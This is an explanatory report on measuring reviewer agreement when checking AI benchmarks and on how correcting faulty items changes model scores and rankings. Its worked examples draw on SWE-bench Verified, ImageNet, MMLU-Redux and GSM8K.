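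With more than two reviewers, observed agreement is averaged over pairs of reviewers. If three reviewers label an item "sound", "sound" and "faulty", one of the three pairs agrees, so the item's agreement is one third. People usually write alpha as 1 minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, which is equivalent to the same formula.

Alpha and some versions of kappa can also give partial credit when ratings are close. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) scored AI models for satellite and map data on several scales. Its raters never differed by more than one level on how easy a model was to obtain and run. Their weighted kappa, which counts small differences less than large ones, was 0.91, higher than their ordinary kappa.

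### Three ways to agree on 92 items out of 100

Suppose two reviewers label 100 items. They both call 90 sound and two faulty, and they disagree on the remaining eight, each flagging four that the other passes. Their raw agreement is 92%. Each has called 94 items sound and six faulty. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would both have said "sound" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the items and "faulty" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4%. Expected agreement is therefore about 88.7%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29.

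A second pair of reviewers agrees that 46 items are sound and 46 are faulty. They disagree on the other eight, with each reviewer flagging four. Raw agreement is still 92%, but the agreement expected by chance is only 50%, so kappa is 0.84. In a third pair, one reviewer flags eight items and the other flags none. Raw and expected agreement are then both 92%, so kappa is zero.

| Labels on 100 items | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 | When one reviewer flags an item, how often the other does too |
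|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 sound, 2 faulty, 8 split evenly | 92% | 88.7% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 2 times in 6 |
| 46 sound, 46 faulty, 8 split evenly | 92% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 46 times in 50 |
| 92 sound, 8 flagged by one reviewer only | 92% | 92% | 0 | 0.91 | Never |

Rare faults make kappa low because chance alone produces so much agreement. In the first case, chance agreement is only 11 percentage points short of perfect agreement, and eight disagreements account for most of that gap. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. The geospatial raters agreed on all 14 models for one attribute, yet their reported kappa is 0.00. When all raters give every case the same score, expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero, so the 0.00 must be a convention.

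Gwet's AC1 is the most common remedy. It keeps kappa's formula but calculates expected agreement differently. For two labels, expected agreement is 2 × (share sound) × (share faulty), or 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11% in the first case. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this value can never exceed 50%, so AC1 stays high when nearly all the labels are the same. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less than kappa across small, lopsided samples.

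Critics reply that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than repairing it. *Multi-Label Agreement* explains that nobody observes "chance" agreement, since it is always calculated from a model of how people would label items if their labels didn't depend on the items. AC1 uses a different model from kappa, and the paper cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement for kappa. A review of *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values or described with kappa's labels, such as "substantial".

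The purpose of a benchmark check is to find faulty items, and AC1 can be high even when reviewers rarely agree on which items those are. AC1 is 0.91 in both the first and third cases, but of the items that at least one reviewer flags, the reviewers agree on only two of ten in the first case and none in the third. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harm from AI, reports a kappa of 0.000 for tasks where one annotator gave every instance the same label. It treats the zero as an artifact and relies on AC1 and raw agreement, which were high. That may be reasonable if nearly every instance was correct. But someone who approved everything without reading it would produce the same numbers, so the zero is at least a reason to check whether the annotator read the instances.

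Krippendorff's alpha doesn't solve the problem. It is also 0.29 in the first case, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that lopsided labels can deflate it, as they do kappa. The simplest solution is to publish the counts, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer. For two reviewers and two labels, this takes only four numbers.

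### What counts as good agreement?

Many papers describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial", following a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary. Krippendorff is stricter, and considers labels unreliable if alpha is below 0.667 and accepts only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

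Klie and colleagues found that most of the alphas in their survey fell below 0.667. About half of the papers that reported agreement did not interpret it, and some called values under 0.3 "reasonable". Klie and colleagues consider all such thresholds arbitrary and suggest comparing a result with earlier work on a similar task. The three pairs of reviewers above are another reason for caution, since a threshold that suits balanced labels may be nearly impossible to reach when faults are rare.

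### The labels behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released the individual labels that its hired developers had given to 1,699 coding tasks while building SWE-bench Verified. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how clearly it described the problem, and again on how well its tests would recognize a valid solution. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, measured how far the developers had agreed. They first reduced the ratings to two labels, with 0 and 1 as acceptable and 2 and 3 as not, because that was the line OpenAI used to filter tasks. Alpha was 0.24 for the clarity of the problem and 0.41 for the tests. (A later passage in the paper gives 0.21 for clarity.)

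Reducing the scale to two categories counts a 1 and a 2 as complete disagreement, just like a 0 and a 3, so some developers may have agreed more closely than the alphas indicate. But a task's inclusion in the benchmark depended on its category, so agreement on the category is what matters for the filter.

Alpha can't accommodate lopsided labels, although Oliva and colleagues chose it because they believed it could. But lopsided labels are not a reason to dismiss the low figures. If each developer flags 20% of tasks as unclear and alpha is 0.24, then when one developer flags a task, a second will flag it 0.20 + 0.24 × 0.80 = 39% of the time. If each flags half of the tasks, the figure rises only to 62%, compared with 50% by chance alone.

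Low agreement greatly increases the number of tasks removed when a single flag can remove a task, as it could under OpenAI's rule. If three developers each flagged 20% of tasks and agreed perfectly, the benchmark would lose 20%. With an alpha of 0.24, it would lose between 36% and 44%, depending on how often all three flagged the same task. Two of the three developers would have considered many of the lost tasks clear.

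Under the rule, every remaining task has three approvals, which are better evidence than one when individual reviewers miss a lot. They are still weaker evidence than they appear, because the reviewers agree so little. In a standard statistical model of such labels (the beta-binomial), with the same 20% flag rate and agreement of 0.24, a second panel of three would flag about a quarter of the tasks that the first panel passed. Which tasks ended up in the benchmark therefore depended partly on who reviewed them.

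Oliva and colleagues also tried the method. Seven software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional experience, labeled 840 tasks from a similar collection, with two researchers labeling each task. They spent the first week studying OpenAI's published labels and explanations and met daily to resolve conflicts, then met at least once a week. The labeling took about 882 hours over seven weeks. Weekly alphas never reached 0.67, ranging from 0.24 to 0.46 for clarity and from −0.012 to 0.39 for tests.

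This team had a reason to emphasize the difficulty, because its paper introduces an automatic tool to replace human labelers. Each weekly figure is also based on only about 120 tasks. Still, experienced people who followed the same criteria did no better than OpenAI's developers, which suggests that the problem is the task or the criteria rather than careless work.

### What raises agreement

Oliva and colleagues conclude that clarity and test quality are subjective. Their weekly results suggest that reviewers also disagreed because they didn't know some projects well enough. Agreement about tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a project the team had already discussed in depth. It was lowest in the fourth week, when they reached SQLGlot, which none of them knew well. They had AI-written summaries of the code and had set aside up to two hours to get to know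 each new project, but this preparation wasn't enough.

This result is consistent with the meta-study that linked more intensive training to higher agreement. Training can give reviewers the same definitions, but not years of experience with a program. When agreement is low, it helps to find out whether reviewers lack shared definitions or experience before rewriting the instructions.

*MULTI3IR* (Song, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a search-engine test built from questions on the Stack Exchange websites. Each question comes with several narrower ones. For example, "Why are so few foods blue?" leads to a question about why blue pigments are rare in nature. Raters judged whether a document fully supported an answer to the narrower question, partially supported it or didn't support it. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose from 0.59 with these three grades to 0.72 when the team merged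 them into two.

Merging grades removes some disagreements but also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can rise or fall. Here it rose. The higher kappa is more relevant because the benchmark kept a document only if it fully supported its question, so the difference between partial and no support didn't affect the result. A team that wants to repair partly supported items would need all three grades, and the relevant kappa would then be 0.59. If developers try several ways of merging grades and report only the highest kappa, it will overstate agreement.

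Song and colleagues also divided the review into small questions. Raters first decided whether a narrower question was relevant to the original, which of the other narrower questions was closest to it, and whether those two were duplicates. They then judged the document against both. Raters qualified by passing a test with 15 such sub-questions. Agreement on the closest question was fairly good, with kappas between 0.69 and 0.74, even though raters had three to five options. The paper doesn't compare this method with asking a single broad question, such as "Does this document support only this question?", so we can't tell whether dividing the review raised agreement.

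Splitting a judgment into parts shows where reviewers disagree. *ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) contains about 10,500 claims about real charts, each with a label for whether the chart supports it and a written explanation. Separate groups of crowdworkers filtered the charts, wrote the claims, and checked the claims and explanations.

| What the workers judged | Randolph's kappa |
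|---|---|
| Whether a chart was usable | 0.66 |
| Whether a claim's label was right | 0.62 |
| Whether an explanation was right | 0.51 |

It makes sense that claims were easier than explanations, because a chart either supports a claim or doesn't, while an explanation can be partly right, and reviewers then have to decide how much it can leave out. Separate figures for the two let a developer see that explanations need clearer rules or an extra check, which a single question about whether the whole entry was correct would have hidden. Akhtar and colleagues later had graduate students check every claim and explanation in the test sets.

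The kappas of 0.62 for claims and 0.51 for explanations aren't directly comparable with the other figures in this section, because Randolph's kappa sets expected agreement at one divided by the number of labels, however often people use each label. With two labels, 0.62 corresponds to raw agreement of 81%, and 0.51 to 76%. An ordinary kappa for the claims would be similar, since about half are supported and half refuted. But if most of the explanations were right, an ordinary kappa for them would be lower than 0.51, and the gap between claims and explanations would be wider.

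When the geospatial raters scored how well developers supported their models, they disagreed twice, both times about whether a detailed "read me" file should count as much as a documentation website. One sentence in the instructions can settle such a question. Klie and colleagues recommend calculating agreement for each label and each pair of reviewers, because an overall figure can't show whether disagreement comes from a vague boundary between labels or from one careless reviewer. If reviewers keep confusing two labels, merging the labels may be better than training the reviewers again.

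### What agreement doesn't show

Agreement between reviewers is evidence that labels are reliable, but not that they are valid, because reviewers can make the same mistake. If both people who check the bicycle chart overlook its caption, they will both wrongly answer 6.

In their survey, Klie and colleagues describe a check that missed most of the errors in TACRED, a dataset for training programs to recognize relations between people, places and organizations in text. Crowdworkers validated a quarter of the labels, and the dataset's creators then inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later inspected every example and put the figure at 23.9%. If that figure is right, a random 300 should have contained about 72 errors, but the creators found about 20, a gap that chance would almost never produce. More likely, they overlooked errors or applied a more lenient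 standard. Klie and colleagues use this case to argue for larger samples, but a larger sample wouldn't have fixed either problem.

Agreement also depends on when it is measured. Suppose the first pair of reviewers in the table discuss their eight disagreements before anyone calculates kappa. They settle six of them, calling three of the items sound and three faulty. Raw agreement rises to 98% and kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.82. The labels may well be better after the discussion, but the new kappa no longer measures how well two people agree when they judge independently. Deleting the eight items instead would raise kappa to 1. *Move Fast and Mend Things* avoids this problem by reporting agreement from before its annotators resolved their differences.

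Agreement measured on a sample can also look more precise than it is. In the first case, if both reviewers had called one more item faulty instead of sound, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.39. If they had agreed on one fewer faulty item and called it sound instead, kappa would have fallen to 0.16. When faults are rare, a kappa from 100 items depends on a handful of those items. Song and colleagues measured agreement on 30 questions in each of five categories, and a single rater labeled the rest. Klie and colleagues recommend having at least two people label every item, which would avoid relying on a sample but roughly double the cost.

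A random sample can also hide low agreement on hard items, which most need a second opinion. If reviewers agree on 98% of a benchmark's 900 easy items and 60% of its 100 hard ones, their overall agreement is 94%. A random sample of 100 items would include only about ten hard ones, too few to measure agreement on them reliably. Developers can sample more of the hard items and report agreement on easy and hard items separately.

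### More reviewers per item, or more items?

A project with money for 3,000 reviews could have one person check each of 3,000 items, or three people check each of 1,000. Suppose, as in the earlier example of three reviewers, that 10% of items are faulty, each reviewer independently catches 60% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound items, and any flag removes an item. The table shows the results under each plan for a model that answers 80% of sound items correctly but is marked wrong on every faulty one.

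| | 3,000 items, one reviewer each | 1,000 items, three reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| Items left | 2,550 | about 660 |
| Faulty share of those | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Points lost to faulty items | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Margin of error on the score | ±1.7 points | ±3.1 points |

The larger benchmark is probably better for ranking models, because faulty items lower every model's score by a similar amount. The smaller one is better for measuring how close a model is to a perfect score, because adding items doesn't remove the loss from faulty ones. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to write items. At GPQA's rates, a new question with one expert check takes about 45 minutes and another check on an existing question takes 15, so adding reviewers often takes less time than adding questions.

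The main research on this choice concerns questions of opinion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models on tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. Model A gives each possible label as often as people do. Model B does the same but with some added noise, so A is better by construction. They varied both the total number of human ratings and the number of raters per item, and looked for the smallest total that could reliably show A's advantage.

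The best balance between items and raters depended on the scoring metric. Accuracy compares a model's most common label with the majority human label, while total variation measures how far the distribution of a model's labels is from the distribution of human labels. Many items with one or two raters each usually worked best for accuracy, and dozens of raters or more per item worked best for total variation. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual three to five raters are often not enough. That advice fits benchmarks that try to capture a range of opinion, but it doesn't follow from the accuracy results.

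*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes even the accuracy results less certain. It resampled real ratings instead of drawing them from a fitted formula. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings that worked in each study, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

| Ratings of | Accuracy, first study | Total variation, first study | Accuracy, follow-up |
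|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 5,000 (40) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 10,000 (100) |

In two of the three datasets, the follow-up needed far more ratings, and many more raters per item, to show a difference in accuracy. The advice to prefer more items over more raters per item when scoring against a majority label is therefore not settled.

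The most extreme designs aren't worth copying either. With 120 raters per item, a thousand ratings cover only eight comments. That can be enough in the simulation because model B is noisier than model A by the same amount on every item. Real models have different strengths, and eight comments couldn't cover everything people consider toxic. The first study's team acknowledges that it didn't try other kinds of noise or check its results against newly collected data.

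The follow-up was mainly meant to correct the earlier work's assumption that every rating is independent. In practice one person rates many items, and someone who is strict about one comment is usually strict about the next. In the toxicity data, the same raters had labeled comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot data, tracking each rater across items also weakened the evidence that 5,000 ratings could provide. The p-value (the chance of so large a difference if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045.

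The same applies to benchmark reviewers, because in most projects a few reviewers each check a large share of the items. Seven people supplied the 1,680 pairs of ratings in the SPICE team's own labeling, so one reviewer with an unusual idea of what makes a task clear could have affected hundreds of pairs. An estimate that counts only items will understate the uncertainty, and having the same seven people review more items won't correct that.

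## What does correcting a benchmark do to scores and rankings?

How much faulty items distort a model's score depends on the defect rate r (the share of items with a fault), the model's accuracy a on the sound items, and the chance g that its response to a faulty item matches the answer key anyway. The score is

(1 − r)a + rg

Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's items are faulty and every model matches the answer key on a tenth of those. A model that answers 90% of the sound items correctly then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, one that answers 95% correctly scores 86.5%, and one that answers all of them correctly scores 91%. The faults lower the first two models' scores by 8 and 8.5 points and narrow the gap between them from 5 points to 4.5, but they don't change the ranking.

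Faulty items lower a model's score by r(a − g), so weak models lose fewer points. In the same example, a model that gets 20% of the sound items right would score 19%. Models can still lose many points on a hard benchmark if many of its items are faulty. The repairs in HLE-Verified raised scores by about 8 to 12 points.

### How the order can reverse

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items have faulty answer keys. Model A gets 95% of the sound items right and matches 10% of the faulty keys, so it scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 86.5%. Model B gets only 90% of the sound items right, but it was trained on the benchmark and memorized enough of the answers to match 60% of the faulty keys, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87% and ranks first. Deleting the faulty items would put Model A ahead by 5 points.

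This takes a large difference in g. Model B overtakes Model A only if

g_B − g_A > (a_A − a_B) × (1 − r)/r

With a defect rate of 10%, the last factor is 9, so Model B needs an advantage of more than 45 points on the faulty items to make up a 5-point deficit on the sound ones. With a defect rate of 3%, it couldn't make up that deficit even by matching every faulty key. Deleting the faulty items therefore can't reverse a lead on the published score that is larger than the defect rate. Correcting them could in theory reverse a lead of up to twice the defect rate, since one model can lose credit for an item while the other gains it.

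Models seem to differ in how much they have memorized. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested models on GSM1k, a set of new problems comparable to those in GSM8K. Accuracy was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops. Many leading models had almost no drop.

A model can also match faulty answer keys because it learned from labels with the same faults. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examines tests in which a program decides which dictionary sense of a word a sentence uses. Programs trained on an older set of human labels had stayed at 79% to 83% for a decade. One round of corrections to the test labels raised their scores by barely a point, while leading language models gained ten points over successive rounds. When the project also corrected the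 training labels and retrained three of the older programs, their scores rose by several points.

### ImageNet

Some of the best evidence on rankings comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ImageNet and nine other test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged examples whose labels didn't fit a trained model's predictions. Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they judged a sample. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

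About half of the flagged examples were errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. It was about 6% for ImageNet.

Correcting ImageNet's labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, but on the mislabeled images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet fell from first under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to reproduce the labelers' systematic mistakes.

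The method used to find the errors probably exaggerated this reversal. The program used predictions from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, to flag images, and the comparison included only images for which crowdworkers preferred the program's suggested label. Models that resemble ResNet-50 would therefore tend to do badly on the old labels and well on the new ones.

After Northcutt and colleagues excluded images with no clear answer, mislabeled images made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to have much effect on the overall ranking. The team calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if mislabeled images made up about 9% of the set.

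Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled all 50,000 images. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object that a person notices immediately, and could consult suggestions from models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images showed objects from more than one category. The table gives the scores of ten models on the 48,114 images that contain at least one of ImageNet's categories.

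| Model | Score and rank, original labels | Score and rank, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% (1st) | 91.38% (1st) |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% (2nd) | 90.52% (2nd) |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07% (3rd) | 88.23% (5th) |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% (4th) | 88.99% (3rd) |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% (5th) | 87.69% (7th) |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% (6th) | 88.43% (4th) |
| SigLIP | 84.87% (7th) | 87.86% (6th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% (8th) | 77.64% (8th) |
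| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% (9th) | 77.04% (9th) |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% (10th) | 74.87% (10th) |

The five models originally ranked third to seventh were within 2.2 points of each other, and all five changed places after the correction. Although 12% of the labels were wrong, four of the 45 pairs of models switched order, and the largest lead to disappear was 1.6 points. Kendall's tau, a common summary of such changes, is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, which here is (41 − 4)/45 = 0.82.

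The three SigLIP models overtook others because they gained 2 to 3 points, while the models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2. We would expect this if the models trained on those labels had learned some of the labelers' mistakes. But part of each gain comes from more lenient scoring, because under the new labels a model gets credit for naming any labeled object in the image.

### When the faults are concentrated

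A benchmark with a moderate overall defect rate can have much higher rates in some parts. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts decided, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the answer key. Where possible, they also looked up the question's original source.

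"Are We Done with MMLU?" reports faults in more than 9% of the MMLU questions sampled. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%, because the larger subjects tended to have lower fault rates. The rate was 57% in virology, 26% in logical fallacies and over 20% in college chemistry. In virology, the answer key was wrong for about 30% of the questions. One question asked for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, and the keyed answer was to send in European and American army teams.

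Ten leading models originally scored between 55% and 60% in virology, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among these models to joint first. Its original rank of 16th comes from a leaderboard with many more models. Only 43 virology questions were sound, so the difference between 86% and 93% is three questions.

Removing faulty questions can't explain some of the reported changes. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. Because it originally got only 9% of the questions wrong, a fall that large would require removing at least 84% of all the questions, and no subject had a defect rate near that. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the prompts or the way the graders extracted answers.

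In professional law, more than 10% of the questions had faults, but most models' scores changed by only a few points. Some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence of memorization. A simpler explanation is that the questions don't state that US law applies, but models answer according to US law anyway and so match the key.

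A fault in a grader can affect every item. Xiao and Cai collected one response per question from each of three models and scored the same responses before and after correcting each benchmark. For RuleArena Tax, they corrected the 27 wrong reference answers. For LegalBench's numeric tax questions, they repaired the grader, which had deleted decimal points and couldn't accept zero. They changed ConditionalQA's grader to count questions with missing model output as wrong instead of leaving them out.

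| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax, correct out of 300 | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| LegalBench tax, correct out of 96 | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

In RuleArena Tax, correction left the ranking unchanged but reduced Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 questions to four. In LegalBench, Luna fell from first to last. Its original one-question lead meant nothing because the grader was rejecting nearly all correct answers. The new ranking isn't reliable either, because a difference of four questions out of 96 could easily be due to chance.

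Correcting a benchmark can lower scores, as it did on ConditionalQA. The old grader left out questions for which a model had no valid output. Luna had 24 of these out of 285 and Gemma had 53, so Gemma's results were averaged over only 232 questions. Counting those questions moved Luna slightly ahead of Gemma.

### Near the top of the scale

When models answer nearly everything correctly, faulty items can account for most of their apparent mistakes. Suppose one model fails 1% of the sound items and another fails 2%. If 5% of all items are faulty, and each model matches the answer key on 10% of those, their published error rates are about 5.5% and 6.4%. The second model then looks only slightly worse, although it makes twice as many real mistakes.

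Faults in labels matter more for strong systems, which make fewer errors overall. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, nine items have disputed labels. These items can explain at most 9 of the 125 errors made by a weak system. The best system made only 11 errors, and two were on disputed items. In word-sense tests, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* found that label errors determine the ranking once systems score above 90%.

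Developers often stop using a benchmark at this point and attribute the models' remaining errors to bad questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested that assumption by cleaning up samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks, and GSM8K-Platinum came from this work. They had several leading models answer each question, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and deleted poorly written questions.

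In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, 26 were deleted and one was corrected, or 9% in all, though the paper's introduction gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%. One deleted problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K at the time. If 9% of the questions are faulty, even a model that answered all the sound ones correctly would need to match the answer key on 44% of the faulty ones to score 95%. So g must be much higher on this benchmark than the 10% in the earlier example, probably because models often guess the intended meaning of a badly worded problem.

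For most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures, but the models also got some valid questions wrong. One such question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink" and asks whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered incorrectly. Correcting a benchmark where models score near the maximum can therefore make it useful again, because each remaining failure is more likely to be the model's mistake.

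### Benchmarks built from other benchmarks

Errors can spread when developers build a new benchmark from an old one, and correcting the old benchmark doesn't remove them from the new one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro unchanged in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of the same question.

Volkov and colleagues estimated how common label errors are in six benchmarks that use ImageNet's categories. They took the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, chose the same category, and counted how often that category differed from the label. The rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet, and they conclude that the derived benchmarks amplify ImageNet's errors.

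This comparison shows that the derived benchmarks contain errors, but not that they contain more than ImageNet, where 12% of the original labels were wrong. The ImageNet rate in the comparison comes from the corrected labels, so it measures how often the two models make the same mistake, not how often the original labels were wrong. Subtracting it from each derived benchmark's rate gives a minimum share of wrong labels, between 1.5% and 6% of the images.

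ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, has the highest ratio, 5.8. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had one person label a sample of the set without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 images the annotator could decide on, 10% had a wrong label, about the same as in ImageNet. ImageNet-A's developers had people pick out clear images after the models failed, which may have removed many of the bad labels.

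ImageNet-Hard's labels are much worse. Its developers kept images that a model called CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed and cropped versions. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and according to Volkov and colleagues' labels, the key has no correct answer for 32% of those. For the other half, Guo's annotator labeled a sample of 200 images and could decide 143, of which 41% had a wrong label, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The true figure may be higher, because the annotator missed four of 14 known errors in a separate check.

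Guo also measured how strongly filters like ImageNet-Hard's select for wrong labels. In ImageNet as a whole, 11% of labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Only 11% of those images had a correct label and a single labeled object that none of the models could name, which is what a developer would want from such a filter.

Even so, correcting ImageNet-Hard changed the ranking of 103 models only moderately. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93 for the images from ImageNet and 0.90 for a sample of the whole benchmark, where two AI models supplied the corrections. A tau of 0.93 means that about 3.5% of pairs switched order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. With so many models, most pairs are probably far enough apart that even many faults won't reverse them, but someone choosing between the top two can't count on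 such a gap.

### Audits that inspect only failures

Many auditors save time by inspecting only the items where models' answers were marked wrong. This finds correct answers that were marked wrong because of a faulty key, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct. Corrected scores then tend to be too high, and a model that benefits from faulty keys can keep its advantage.

Suppose the benchmark for Models A and B has 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, and the auditors delete every faulty item they find. For the table, suppose also that the two models match faulty keys independently.

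| Items the auditors inspect | Faulty items found | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Those Model B gets wrong | 40 | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| Those Model A gets wrong | 90 | 95.1% | 89.7% |
| Those either model gets wrong | 94 | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| All | 100 | 95.0% | 90.0% |

If the auditors rely on Model B's failures, both scores rise and the wrong model stays in first place. Using several models helps unless they all match the same faulty keys. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 GSM8K problems and inspected those on which one model, o3, disagreed with the key. It found 11 wrong answers and nine ambiguous questions, or 2% of the 1,000. Vendrow and colleagues found 9%, using several models and perhaps a stricter standard for wording, but they acknowledge that even their count is a lower bound.

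ImageNet-Hard shows how much this bias can affect a score. Guo first added the correct categories to the answer key but left the original labels in place, so models gained credit for right answers and kept credit for wrong ones that matched the original labels. The best model's score rose by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only categories that were actually in the image, the same model gained just 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3% on a slightly smaller set. About a quarter of its original errors now counted as correct, but 13% of its original correct answers now counted as wrong because they named things that weren't in the image.

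The bias is smaller when a model is unlikely to match a wrong reference answer by accident. Correcting the reference answers in RuleArena Tax changed 61 responses from rejected to accepted and only one from accepted to rejected. A model's calculation will rarely produce the same wrong dollar amount as a faulty program, but a model can easily confuse the same two snake species that a human labeler confused.

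The best safeguard is to inspect a random sample of unflagged items. Northcutt and colleagues had experts do this for 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, and 16% had a fault. This raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. The experts and the crowdworkers found almost the same share of errors on flagged images, so stricter judging doesn't explain the increase. In more than half of the newly found faults, however, the original label was correct but a second category also applied.

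## Why do human-verified benchmarks still contain errors?

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which three developers had checked each task. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because many of the tasks rejected correct solutions. The company instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks people had also checked, but withdrew that recommendation five months later. Published audits of both benchmarks show which faults the reviewers missed and, to some extent, why.

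### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass on a correct fix. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. A model gets credit only if both sets pass.

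The tests come from the original fix, and programmers mostly wrote them to confirm that fix, not to accept every fix that would work. In OpenAI's example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. A model could make the setting work and still fail, because the test passes only if the function warns that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the project's programmers chose after a discussion the model can't see.

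### The 2024 screening

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Its engineers first carefully labeled 50 tasks and used them as an entry test, giving each applicant detailed feedback. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 for unclear issues and for unfair tests. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major problem.

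OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or 3 removed the task. This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1% as having unfair tests. With the other problems included, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. About 540 remained, and OpenAI released 500 of them, including as many as possible of those with the longest estimated times.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Removing hard tasks could explain part of the rise, so OpenAI also compared scores on tasks with similar estimated completion times. Scores rose within those groups too, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. This is good evidence that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

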